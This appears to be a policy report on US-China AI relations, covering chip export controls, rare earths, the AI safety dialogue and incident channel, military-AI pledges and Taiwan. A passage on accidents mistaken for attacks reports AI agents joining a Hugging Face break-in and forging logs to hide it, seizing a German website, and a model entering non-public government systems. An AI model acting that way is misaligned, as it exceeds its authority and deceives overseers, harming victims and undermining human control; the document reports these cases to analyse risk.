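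The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but allows some sales of an older Nvidia chip, the H200. In May 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, according to ICAS (2026), a Washington research institute. If ten companies had bought their full quotas, China would have received 750,000 chips.

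Few orders are known to have followed. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and in 2025 it discouraged them from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The licences resemble market allocation because a government decides who may buy and how much, but Washington set the quotas alone and Beijing had no obligation to fill them.

Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Exporters also need additional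 licences to sell to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China.

Accounts differ on when the rule takes effect. Tang says it took effect immediately; AsiaOne gives the date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met; and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect after 90 days.

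A scandal partly explains the timing. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. But the rule also shows that the same American officials handle both the truce and the restrictions. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was leading the trade talks with China at the time.

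### Rare earths and China's own AI controls

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and fighter jets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. That October it announced much broader rules, which would have covered some products made in other countries with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the broader rules after the Busan meeting but kept the April licence requirement.

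American descriptions of China's promises became weaker over the next year. In November 2025 the White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. In May 2026 it said China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages. By September the two countries were still working on those concerns, aiming to return shipments to "appropriate levels". Either the White House oversold the first agreement, China retreated from it, or both.

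In October 2026 China also proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers restricted models deployed overseas, but not models that foreigners use through websites or apps. A foreign hospital could therefore keep using such a model online, but the Chinese developer would need permission to install it on the hospital's own computers. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

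Both governments now claim a right to decide what foreign companies do with their technology. Each also gives the other a reason to become self-sufficient. American chip controls make Chinese chips more attractive to Beijing, and China's licensing of rare-earth exports encourages Americans to open their own mines. If those efforts succeed, both countries will be safer from a cutoff, but each will have less reason to avoid provoking the other.

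### The contest for other countries' customers

Both governments also want the rest of the world to use their AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote "full-stack" export packages, which combine American chips, data centres, models and applications. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with a limit of 35,000 chips per company.

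China has competed mainly with cheap open models and has offered itself as a partner to developing countries. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2026 China announced new AI partnerships in Shanghai. A government can sign a partnership with China and still order its chips from Nvidia, so the value of these partnerships to Chinese companies will depend on how much customers buy.

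Many customers would rather not choose between Chinese and American suppliers. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its language model, Sea-Lion, on Alibaba's open model Qwen, although the country is also a centre for American chips and cloud services. A country can run a Chinese model on American hardware, so a sale by one side is not always a loss for the other. The contest becomes closer to zero-sum when a supplier's terms forbid customers from using the two together.

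Washington's security policy can hinder its efforts to sell American technology abroad. When BIS announced the November rule, it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology". Yet the rule adds paperwork for buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, large countries where Chinese companies also want customers. Few buyers will switch if the licences are quick and predictable, but if they are slow, a Chinese supplier with enough chips to sell could win orders even if its chips were worse.

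### Could China and the United States divide the AI market?

China and the United States could try to divide the market by territory, with American companies supplying some countries and Chinese companies others. They could also divide it by use, so that both sold AI for shops and schools anywhere but kept out of each other's military and government systems. Or they could set quotas, with China perhaps guaranteeing American chip companies a share of its market in return for the United States letting in Chinese AI services.

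A 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan is a precedent for a quota in chips. Japan promised to open its chip market and to monitor its export prices. A confidential side letter recorded an American expectation that foreign companies would have 20 percent of Japan's market within five years, and they reached that share in 1992. But Japan depended on the United States for its defence, so neither government had to worry that the chips would help an enemy.

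A deal of this kind might make an AI race less intense. In the earlier example, where the winner shares its prize, both governments did better by holding back once second place was worth enough. A guaranteed share of the world's AI business could make second place more bearable commercially. But it wouldn't reduce the fear of military defeat, and if that fear drives the race, a share of the market won't stop it.

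Third countries would have good reason to object, because competition between Chinese and American suppliers lets them bargain over price, data and control. They would lose that bargaining power if the two superpowers assigned them a supplier. The European Community objected even to the 1986 agreement, complaining that Japan's monitoring of export prices was raising what Europeans paid for chips, and in 1988 a trade panel ruled that parts of the system broke international rules. China's pledge to buy American soybeans also hurts Brazil, its largest supplier, because some of those soybeans would otherwise come from Brazilian farmers.

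Companies would disagree about dividing markets, because some might welcome a protected territory while others would lose their best foreign market. USCBC (2026), a council of American companies that do business in China, found that 80 percent of the members it surveyed considered operating and investing there important to their global competitiveness. Companies that join such a council are more likely than most to think so, but they are also the ones that would lobby against a division. Open models pose a more practical problem because anyone can download them, so their makers could not confine them to an assigned territory.

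Competing companies that divided customers among themselves would break competition law in the United States, the European Union and China, though government orders can give them some protection. When American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, the companies said Chinese law had required them to coordinate. A jury found for the buyers and the trial court ordered the companies to pay about $147 million, but an appeals court threw out the case in 2021 out of respect for China's legal system. A European court would not have to defer in the same way to an agreement that Europe had not joined.

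WTO rules also forbid governments from agreeing to limit exports in order to protect a trading partner's industry. The rules have exceptions for national security, and the WTO has had no working appeals court since 2019, so they might not stop two governments determined to go ahead. They would still give other countries grounds to retaliate.

A global division of AI markets is therefore conceivable but unlikely. An agreement limited to certain uses seems more realistic, because each government already keeps the other country's technology out of its most sensitive systems. Such an agreement would mostly formalise what they do now, and it would leave third countries free to choose their suppliers.

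### Why soybeans are easier than chips

A cargo of soybeans barely affects the military balance, so neither government has much reason to worry about which side gains more from the sale. But this doesn't fully explain the trade record, because wheat and corn have just as little military effect, and in early November American figures still showed no sales of either to China in the current marketing year.

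The soybean pledge is also easier to check and to keep than the $17 billion pledge. It sets one number for one product, and the US Department of Agriculture publishes sales every week, so both sides can track China's purchases. State-owned companies did much of the buying in late 2025, and they can follow a government target even when the price is unattractive. The $17 billion pledge covers many products, has an unclear starting date and partly depends on private demand.

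Chips lack nearly all of these advantages. The American government wants to sell soybeans, and the Chinese government is willing to buy them. But Washington doesn't want to sell its best chips, and Beijing is reluctant to let Chinese companies buy the H200, which Washington will sell. Computing power is also hard to count, since a customer in Shanghai can use a machine in Malaysia without any hardware crossing a border.

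Mistakes are also harder to undo with chips than with soybeans. If the soybean deal collapses, China can buy more from Brazil, and American farmers lose sales but can look for other customers. If a chip deal collapses, the seller can't take back the chips it has delivered or the models that Chinese companies have trained on them. The buyer fears that the seller will cut off supplies once Chinese companies depend on them. Both sides would therefore want strong guarantees before they began.

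So far the two governments have come closest to a deal on strategic goods by agreeing not to tighten some of their controls. After the Busan meeting, China suspended its broader rare-earth rules, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Neither had to sell anything it considered dangerous or trust the other to keep supplying it. Both wanted to avoid a sudden cutoff, which was enough for a truce but not for a settlement of who may buy chips and rare earths.

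## AI catastrophe: what both governments have said and done

Both governments know roughly how much a cutoff of chips or rare earths would hurt them, because each has threatened the other with one. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so it is harder to tell how much either government fears one. Their official documents give some indication, but their conduct in talks since 2023 is more informative.

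*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and sorts 430 passages by the risk or remedy each describes. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country said to its own people. It finds at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy.

But the comparison uses documents collected in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, especially Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The comparison is therefore a better guide to Beijing's current views than to Washington's, though Chinese policy has also changed since then.

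### Loss of control

In the 2024 documents, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but much more American concern. The two governments have since moved in opposite directions.

Chinese officials revised the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework was produced by TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. The revised version makes preventing loss of control one of its principles, and does not rule out that future systems could copy themselves, acquire outside resources and compete with people for control. In late August 2026, China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Laurie Chen, Reuters, 2026).

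The Trump administration usually describes the same problem as one of reliability. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that advanced AI is hard to use in defence because experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It recommends research on understanding and controlling models, but mainly so that Americans can rely on them. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

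This doesn't show that Beijing is more frightened than Washington. The TC260 framework is non-binding guidance. Xi usually calls for "human control" without specifying which humans, and a government that censors its companies' chatbots has reasons to want control of AI besides preventing catastrophe. Frieden warns against inferring goals from behaviour, and the same caution applies to inferring them from words. A country that is behind in a race has a reason to recommend caution whether or not it is afraid. In the same week as the regulator's warning, a blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on the most advanced AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models.

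American policy is also more cautious than the president's remarks. Lawder and Freifeld report that in November Bessent listed "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" among the subjects he expected to discuss with China. He did not say whether he meant preventing a system from escaping its operators' control or merely having a person approve its decisions.

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

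The official texts are most alike on misuse. Both governments have warned that AI could help people make biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers even in 2024, although the two countries were testing for different things.

CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, tested whether models would produce text about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content along with gambling and pornography. The test in Biden's order was how much more a model would help a weapon-maker than the internet already did. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if it refused every question that contained a forbidden word but still guided a patient amateur through each step. A model that repeated facts from a school textbook could fail the first and pass the second, because it would give a terrorist nothing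 new. TC260 included chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard in 2024 and removed them from a later draft, though its 2025 framework covers them. Even if both governments worry about pathogens, their experts would therefore still have many differences to discuss.

Cyberattacks now get more attention in Washington. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI that told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of access, mostly to check for cybersecurity risks, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The order rejects mandatory licensing. By early September the government had not released the criteria for these reviews.

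Before the September talks, American officials also suggested that Chinese and American AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks. But one of Chen's sources said that Washington was worried about a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. It also wanted to complain about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the output of a rival's. These are worries about China itself, not about criminals whom both countries want to stop. Bessent combined the two kinds of worry in November, when he said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

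An agreement to share information about AI-enabled hacking could still help against gangs that attack hospitals or banks in both countries. It would be less useful against an attack that one government had ordered, since that government would have no reason to report it.

### An accident mistaken for an attack

The danger that Xiao Qian described, of officials mistaking a malfunction for a deliberate attack, barely appears in either country's domestic policy. Siddiqui and colleagues graded the overlap between the two countries' documents on eight kinds of risk, none of which covers this danger. That is partly because they studied civilian documents and partly because the danger became practical only recently.

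Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and forged logs to try to hide what they had done, Chen reports. Another swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website that spring and turned it into a noticeboard for other agents. OpenAI has also said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

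None of these targets was Chinese. If one had been a ministry in Beijing, Chinese investigators would have found an intrusion from a leading American company's systems and, in the Hugging Face case, forged logs. They would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion. According to an analysis from Tsinghua University, there is so much mistrust between major powers that officials could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation.

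The governments' joint statements on this danger go further than their domestic policies. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Bessent later said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the list of results Xinhua published. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it could cover a crisis caused by an AI system's mistake at sea or in the air.

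### From Bletchley to Lima, 2023–2024

China and the United States first endorsed a common statement on catastrophic AI risk, the Bletchley Declaration, in November 2023 at Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. In all, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed it. The declaration says that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or problems of control, but it does not commit its signatories to any particular safeguard.

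Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Fudan University. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and lasted a day. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI. Beijing said it had objected to American technology restrictions, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Knight and Singer blame the talks' failure on the mismatch between the technical experts America sent and the diplomats China sent. That mismatch was real, but each government also came with a complaint about the other that better experts could not have settled.

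The next week, China did not join the governments' statement at a follow-up summit in Seoul, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the summit's pledges for companies. That year, China co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN on safe and trustworthy AI.

Biden and Xi reached the most definite agreement of the period when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments' written accounts of the meeting affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Washington had already adopted this policy in 2022, but Beijing had not previously endorsed it publicly in these terms.

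The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems used to warn leaders of an attack. A president could personally order a launch after an AI system had falsely detected incoming missiles, and still keep the pledge. Preventing an accidental war would also require rules about warning systems, and the two governments agreed on none in Lima.

### Two years without talks

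Officials had expected a second round of AI talks after Geneva, but it did not take place before Biden left office. After Trump returned, his administration imposed tariffs and tightened chip restrictions. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The next official talks on AI came more than two years after Geneva.

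Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on it between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced the plan by then, though Trump and Bessent had confirmed it informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

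According to GCSP, Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. But the AI passages that the governments published in September contain no such protocol.

Chinese officials pressed for the talks that summer. According to Chen's sources, they repeatedly stressed the talks' importance in preparatory meetings and saw them as a major result for the coming summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, told her that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether Washington regulated its most advanced models enough. The concern is reasonable, since American AI agents might enter Chinese systems by mistake. It may also be convenient, because stricter American rules would give Chinese companies time to catch up.

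The teams finally discussed AI on the weekend before Xi arrived in Washington, alongside their economic and trade consultations (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Bessent, who led the American side, focused on creating a channel for incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

### What each government said it had agreed

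The September texts are close enough to compare line by line, because *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passage from each. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in November differ much more:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **September: name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **September: status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
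| **September: purpose** | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| **September: next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **September: incidents** | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| **November: control of AI** | Trump opposed global regulation | Both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
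| **November: military decisions** | Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention |

The September differences are small. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments evidently counted the weekend talks as part of the dialogue. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Beijing still called it AI in its text a day later. Superintelligence in the usual sense doesn't yet exist, so an official who read "SI incidents" that way would conclude that the channel covered almost nothing that has happened so far.

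The Chinese statement was a single page and light on details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American statement was no more specific about AI. The close match between the two shows that officials negotiated the wording, but they reached that match by agreeing on very little.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour and discussed AI among many other subjects. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not define it. BigGo Finance also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither government has published a list of them. In the Chinese account, published by Xinhua, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks. That account does not mention guardrails or the armed forces.

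### The pledge nobody wrote down

In a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described what could be its most important result. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said, and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He added that the two sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks contains this pledge.

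His sentences describe more than one rule. Requiring people to take part in "any" military decision would forbid a drone to pick its own target, but requiring them only for the launch of a "major" operation would let a general order an attack and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. Both armed forces could easily accept the narrower rule, because neither has announced a plan to let software start a war.

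Earlier policy suggests both governments would resist the broader one. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can allow a weapon to select its own targets once someone has launched it. China has told the UN it would support a ban on autonomous weapons, but it has described the unacceptable ones so narrowly, for example as weapons nobody can stop once they have started, that the ban would not cover most practical designs. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 governments, not including China or the United States, signed a non-binding declaration on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

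More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The pledge may still have some value, because Xi may have agreed to it in person, and a private understanding between leaders can guide their armed forces. The Lima pledge is much narrower, but it is also much firmer because both governments published it. The only public statement of what the Shenzhen pledge requires is an interview with the American Treasury secretary.

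Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. This is most plausible while human involvement puts a military at little disadvantage. If automated forces began to react much faster than forces that waited for a person, each country would have a military reason to loosen its interpretation of "involved". Without a written text, neither could easily say that the other had broken the rule.

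### What is missing

The incident channel has no public definition of an incident. Public statements also don't specify who would staff it or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a technical failure could still be mistaken for an attack.

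A channel meant to prevent misunderstandings should have a lower reporting threshold for incidents that reach the other country's government or armed forces than for domestic ones. A threshold based on damage alone might exclude the Australian case, since OpenAI found no sign that anyone's records were exposed. If the same model had entered a Chinese government system, however, Beijing would have needed to hear about it quickly even if it did little harm, because the danger would have come from how Chinese officials interpreted it.

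The time limit for reporting an incident also depends on the report's purpose. GCSP suggests that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours, which resembles the rule in New York's law on advanced AI. That may be soon enough for reporting a stolen model, but it is far too long if the other side's officials are deciding the same day whether they are under attack.

Governments also can't pass on what they don't know. AI agents have operated for months without anyone noticing, and the US federal scheme for testing models before release is voluntary. California and New York require companies to report serious incidents, but the state office would have to pass the report to whoever runs the channel in Washington. China's frameworks also call for rapid reporting, but a Chinese company might hesitate to tell its government about a failure that could embarrass the Party abroad.

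The dialogue's timetable is also vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange due in November. Bessent expected to discuss model testing and human authority over decisions, but China's public summary in September mentioned neither, so these may be topics that the United States wants on the agenda but China has not yet agreed to.

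Neither government has promised to slow down, delay a model or limit what its companies may build. Employees at leading American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have called for "pacing the frontier" to manage the risks. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead is an obstacle to this.

### Global rules and the UN

In Shenzhen, Trump broadened his objection and told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump said he worried that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

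This continues an older dispute about the UN. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can assess evidence but can't regulate anyone, so Washington's objection to the UN's role extended beyond regulation.

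China has obvious reasons to prefer the UN, but they have little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe. Developing countries that borrow from China and buy its technology have most of the votes there. American officials suspect another such reason, which is that China wants UN rules that would suit its own companies and methods of surveillance.

The two governments are less divided than the speeches in Shenzhen suggested. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina around the start of September, China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that discourages governments from making AI-specific regulations. Chen calls this a rare show of alignment with the United States. Signing seems inconsistent with China's many AI regulations, and Beijing may have done it mainly to please Washington three weeks before a state visit. But it suggests that Beijing has not made American support for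 UN rules a condition of talking. The two governments can run an incident channel without agreeing on the UN, although a limit on the most dangerous models would eventually have to bind other countries too.

### Weak interest or new talks?

The simplest defence of this record is that it's only a few months old. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the process will take at least one to two years, because each country needs institutions that can assess models and speak with enough authority to keep agreements. It suggests starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, and only "potentially" moving on to loss of control. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between two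 leaders could make it.

Some of the modesty may also be deliberate. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a non-negotiated exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control deal, and would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. It also recommends that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts, to avoid repeating the Geneva talks. A dialogue that followed this advice would produce few dramatic announcements even if it worked well.

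The two governments first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023. Since then they have held one formal round under Biden, let the process lapse, and restarted it under a new name. If they had regarded AI catastrophe as an emergency, they would probably have found a way to meet during the two-year lapse, as they did over tariffs. They also have not taken some steps that require almost no trust, such as each naming the office that answers the other's calls. Doing so would not reveal secrets or slow any company down.

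If the talks have produced little only because they are new, they should produce a definition of an incident, a list of contacts and a first exercise during 2027. Each would help both sides without requiring either to give up an advantage. If none of these has appeared by the end of that year, that would suggest the talks are held back by something other than inexperience.

Time alone is less likely to produce a commitment to slow down. Trump's stated reason for resisting one doesn't depend on how many meetings officials have held. The Americans in charge appear to fear misuse and misunderstanding enough to talk about them, but not to fear loss of control enough to risk their lead. China's leaders say they fear loss of control, but so far nobody has asked them to give anything up to prevent it. Beijing hasn't publicly offered to hold back its own companies if Washington did the same, and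 such an offer would be better evidence that it means its warnings than anything it has written.

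## Taiwan and the military balance

Taiwan is the best evidence that Chinese and American interests are opposed, and the most likely cause of a war between them. Beijing has always been clear about the island's importance, though it has been vague about what it would give up to prevent an AI catastrophe. In May 2026 Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and that mishandling it would put relations "in great jeopardy", according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). In Shenzhen in November he said that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" to avoid "great turbulence", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

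### What each side says it wants

About 23 million people live in Taiwan, under an elected government with its own army, currency and passports. Japan ruled the island from 1895 until 1945, when the Republic of China took it over. In 1949 the Republic's government lost the Chinese civil war and fled to Taiwan. The People's Republic, which the Communists founded on the mainland, has never governed Taiwan but considers it Chinese territory.

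China says it wants peaceful reunification but won't give up the option of force. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted. The law sets no date or test for the second condition, so Beijing can decide when it has been met.

The United States moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, but doesn't endorse it. It says the two sides should settle the matter peacefully and takes no position on what the settlement should be. Under the 1979 Taiwan Relations Act, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons, but it leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. In polls over the past five years, Taiwanese have split about evenly on whether American troops would come if China invaded, according to *Taiwan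 may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026).

When Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States did not "support" Taiwan independence, he repeated an old American formula. Associated Press' *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026) reports that Xi had pressed him in September to "oppose" it. The stronger word would bring Washington closer to Beijing's claim that Taipei is the one disturbing the peace.

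### Why the island matters

The Communist Party sees Taiwan as the largest issue left unresolved by the civil war, and a leader who appeared to lose it for good might lose power. An elected Chinese government would face similar pressure from the nationalism that worries Mearsheimer.

American officials worry more about location. Taiwan lies in the middle of the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Philippines. Harding (2026) calls this chain a core American interest in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation brief. The nearest Japanese island, Yonaguni, is only about 110 kilometres from Taiwan. From Taiwanese ports, Chinese submarines could reach the deep Pacific without passing through straits that Japan and the United States monitor, and Chinese aircraft and missiles could threaten the sea routes to Japan and the Philippines, both American allies. In November 2025 Japan's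 prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for sending Japanese forces to help an ally. China responded by discouraging travel to Japan and stopping imports of Japanese seafood.

Glaser's argument that the American homeland would be safe without commitments in East Asia also applies to Taiwan. If he is right, the United States could survive losing the First Island Chain, but Japan and the Philippines would be much harder to defend, and they might doubt that Washington would try.

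Taiwan also makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs for AI. An invader would have little chance of keeping the factories running, because they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. A war would therefore cut off both China and America from the chips. But America already bars China from buying the best ones, so a Chinese government that cared mainly about the AI race might think the loss would hurt America more. American export controls therefore weaken one of China's reasons for not attacking Taiwan. New chip factories in Arizona may eventually weaken America's reasons for defending it.

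### The $14 billion package

In December 2025 the United States approved arms sales to Taiwan worth $11.1 billion, then a record. A larger package of about $14 billion has been pending Trump's approval for most of 2026. It includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and radar for the "T-Dome", Taiwan's planned air defence network, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026).

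After the May summit, Trump called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China. His officials have since insisted that policy has not changed. The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official* reports that David Perdue, the American ambassador in Beijing, repeated this after the September summit. But Trump says he discussed the sales with Xi, although Ronald Reagan assured Taipei in 1982 that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about them.

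Beijing prefers to cite a joint statement from the same year, 1982, in which the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. *Trump-Xi meeting could put Taiwan arms sales in focus* (The News International, 2026) reports that, before the September summit, sources told Reuters Xi would use this statement to press for a halt. Reagan had set no end date, and he regarded the reduction as conditional on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. Beijing can therefore accuse Washington of breaking the agreement by selling more weapons, and Washington can accuse Beijing of breaking it by threatening Taiwan.

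Beijing is also believed to have warned that it would cancel the September summit if Trump approved the package. He didn't, and the summit went ahead. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) quotes analysts who thought Washington might keep waiting because the two leaders were due to meet twice more that year. If each summit is a reason to delay, China can hold up the weapons by keeping the meetings going, without making any concessions.

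Diplomacy may not be the only reason the $14 billion package is unsigned. In May officials were checking whether the United States had enough weapons for its war with Iran, and Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence scholar, told Wu and Lai that American factories can't make the missiles fast enough. Taiwan was already waiting for almost $30 billion of earlier orders, and received its first two new F-16V fighters only in October 2026. So signing the package would not strengthen Taiwan's defences for some time, though delaying it now would push deliveries back further.

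Meanwhile China has changed how it applies pressure on Taiwan. It flew about 5,448 military sorties towards the island in 2025 but only 2,401 in 2026 up to 12 November. In June, however, its coast guard began patrolling off Taiwan's east coast, and in the autumn it held unannounced drills with more than 100 vessels in waters near Taiwan and Japan. Arthur Wang of Taiwan's Central Police University says China now practises a blockade in more of its exercises. Coast guard patrols let Beijing act as if it already governed the waters, and they give Washington no obvious moment to respond.

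### Two build-ups that both look defensive

The ship counts below are recent figures from the Pentagon and the US Navy. The other figures come from SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks arms and military spending.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | about $336 billion |
| Share of the economy | 3.1% | about 1.7% |
| Change since 2016, after inflation | up 11% | up 62% |
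| Usable nuclear warheads, January 2026 | about 3,700 | about 620 |
| Warships and submarines | about 290 | more than 370 |
| Aircraft carriers | 11 | 3 |

American military spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because Congress provided no new military aid for Ukraine. Taiwan spent $18.2 billion, 14 percent more than the year before, and has promised to raise its spending from 2.1 to 5 percent of GDP by 2030. Japan spent $62.2 billion.

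Comparing military budgets in dollars understates what China can buy, because soldiers and ships cost less there. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Ship counts overstate China's naval strength, because American ships are larger on average. But the United States spreads its fleet around the world, while China keeps most of its ships within reach of Taiwan.

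Chinese planners face a rival with nearly three times China's military budget and six times its warheads, as the table shows. The United States also has bases in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. China stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles, so its planners must consider how many would survive an American attack. Trump's planned missile shield, the Golden Dome, might stop some of the surviving warheads if China launched them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, conclude that China appears to be deploying a few warheads and building an early-warning system to be surer that it could strike back.

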